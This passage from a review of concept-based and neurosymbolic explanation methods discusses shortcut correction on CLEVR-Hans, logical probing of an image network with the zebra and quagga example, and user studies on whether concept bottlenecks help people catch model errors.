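The CLEVR-Hans experiment also can't show whether people would notice a reasoning shortcut, because it tests a bad rule applied to mostly good concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that models typically get full concept labels on this dataset, which hides any shortcuts that would appear without them.

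### Later work on the same dataset

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses the gap between the two kinds of images to measure robustness to shortcuts. For the three-class models of Stammer and colleagues, this gap narrows from 29 points for the image network to 17 for the object-based model and 9 after correction. However, *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) reports that a neurosymbolic concept learner still does worse when the misleading patterns are absent. The system of Tiwari and colleagues is an exception, with a loss of about one point.

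*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) compares two ways of using feedback, again from a simulated user. The first penalises explanations that rely on the wrong concept, and the second sets that concept to zero. Zeroing is more certain, since the classifier can no longer use the concept, but it can remove too much. In the second class of CLEVR-Hans, "metal" is irrelevant for the sphere but essential for the cube, so zeroing it everywhere would destroy the correct rule along with the wrong one. To avoid this, the user has to be able to refer to the metal of one particular object. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes this kind of feedback as statements in relational logic, and lists extensions to planning and to agents that learn by trial and error.

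### Querying a network in logic

An auditor can also query a network that has no concept layer. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do this with Logic Tensor Networks in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*. For each concept, the user collects example images and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal values. The probes' outputs serve as degrees of truth in fuzzy formulas.

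In one example, researchers trained probes on an image network that recognises zebras. The probes detected concepts such as "stripes" and "member of the horse family", and were trained on 150 images of each concept and 150 counterexamples. The formula "every striped member of the horse family is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 across 3,000 images. Nearly all striped members of the horse family in an ordinary photo collection are zebras, so any accurate zebra classifier would score highly, including one that relied on the mane. The score therefore does not show that the network uses stripes to identify zebras.

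The network classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with brown stripes, as a zebra. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added the rule that a striped member of the horse family is not a zebra unless it is black and white. Five rounds of further training raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94, and the network then gave the quagga a score of only 0.08 for "zebra".

The network still identified the quagga as a striped member of the horse family, with a score of 0.97, so it hadn't satisfied the rule vacuously, as other networks did with the upside-down sixes. An auditor can run this check after any such correction.

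The same loop can address fairness. In earlier experiments predicting income, credit risk and reoffending, a rule required equal outcomes for protected and unprotected groups in the same risk class. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that this improved measures of fairness without reducing accuracy. If the fuzzy "for all" is an average, the rule requires equality only on average, so individual cases can still differ. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also acknowledge that writing queries in logic is not easy. The zebra example is a demonstration by experts, so it isn't evidence that other users could find or fix the fault.

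Sometimes $K$ itself needs correcting. *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen et al., 2026) describes a program that revises a faulty formula using labelled data. In the paper's example, an expert defines birds as animals with hollow bones, which leaves out penguins. The program can add a new concept that a neural network learns from the photographs, and this concept might correspond to having wings. The formula stays readable, but the new concept has no name or intended meaning, so an auditor would have to look at images that activate it and guess what it stands for.

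### Whether concepts help people catch errors

Tests with real users show more modest results. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions of 705 people in two experiments. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, helped by concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow using visible features such as a striped chest. Each model had six concepts and a learned last layer without logical constraints. Participants saw ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

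| Support | Emails: people correct | Birds: people correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the answer, and they did only slightly better than the model's own 80%. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong about an email, which is the case an auditor cares about most. In those cases, 68% of judgements were correct with the concepts and 55% without them, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

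In the bird task, the benefit depended on editing the concepts. About a third of the people who could edit them never did. The rest got 86% of the birds right, significantly more than the 79% scored by people who saw only the model's answer. People who choose to edit may be more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gain, because the same comparison showed no gain in the email task.

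Participants left most of the wrong concepts unchanged. They changed 33% of the wrong bird concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, they changed 22% and 9%, respectively. Some people may have noticed errors without clicking on them. Still, the bird rates suggest that people could add more errors than they fix when the extractor is accurate. If only 10 of 100 concepts were wrong, they would make about three justified corrections and four or five mistaken ones.

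In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottlenecks on 104 lay people playing blackjack and 12 clinicians diagnosing skin conditions. Seeing concepts improved the blackjack players' accuracy, but each of the eight groups had only 13 people and the result was barely significant. Being able to edit the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy in either study.

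In the blackjack games, agreement between player and model rose from 76.7% to 83.3% after the edits. Furby and colleagues take high agreement as a sign of trust, though they think such trust is sometimes misplaced. Agreement may also have risen because edits change the model's answer, so players could adjust the concepts until the model recommended the move they already preferred. An auditor could likewise adjust the concepts until a model gave the diagnosis the auditor already favored.

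The clinicians' edits generally made the concepts more accurate, but not the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs concepts differently from people. With a learned last layer, a clinician can correct every concept and still get a wrong diagnosis. A fixed $K$ should help, because if $K$ is complete, correct concepts always lead to the correct answer.

### How many concepts people can check

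Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups had to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in an image, and the fourth saw example images instead of concepts. The study then measured how well each kind of explanation predicted which of four classes a model would choose:

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Model's choice predicted |
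|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Concepts gave people little advantage over example images and took longer to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing at most 32 concepts, mainly because few participants preferred more. Their figures support a lower limit for auditing, since people missed more than a quarter of the concepts even when there were only eight. The full driving task has about 20, and a long list of alternative concept vectors is even harder to check. A program that used $K$ to show only the concepts responsible for an answer would shorten the work, but the auditor would miss errors in the others.

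*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns a trained network's internal features into true-or-false statements and finds the image regions that make each statement true. It tests a region by blurring it and checking whether the statement becomes false. In a study with 465 people, these explanations helped participants predict the network's answers on new images better than two established concept methods did, and the difference was significant in two of three tasks. The statements describe what the network does, but no outside rule constrains them.

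### The missing comparison

No controlled study seems to have compared logically checked concepts with unconstrained ones among real users. A visible logical derivation may also make people trust wrong answers more, but this is unclear. The worry is reasonable because a model with swapped concepts can give a flawless derivation for every decision. The bottleneck experiments provide only indirect evidence. Bogani and colleagues found no overall increase in trust when people saw concepts, and those who edited them were slightly less convinced that the model could outperform a novice.

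Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanations for neural networks and found that few involved human subjects. They call for either user studies or evaluation protocols designed around auditors for high-stakes uses.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to show two groups the same images, concepts and answers, with some concepts deliberately swapped, and to show only one group how each answer follows from $K$. If that group reported fewer swaps, the derivation would be making people less likely to check the image.
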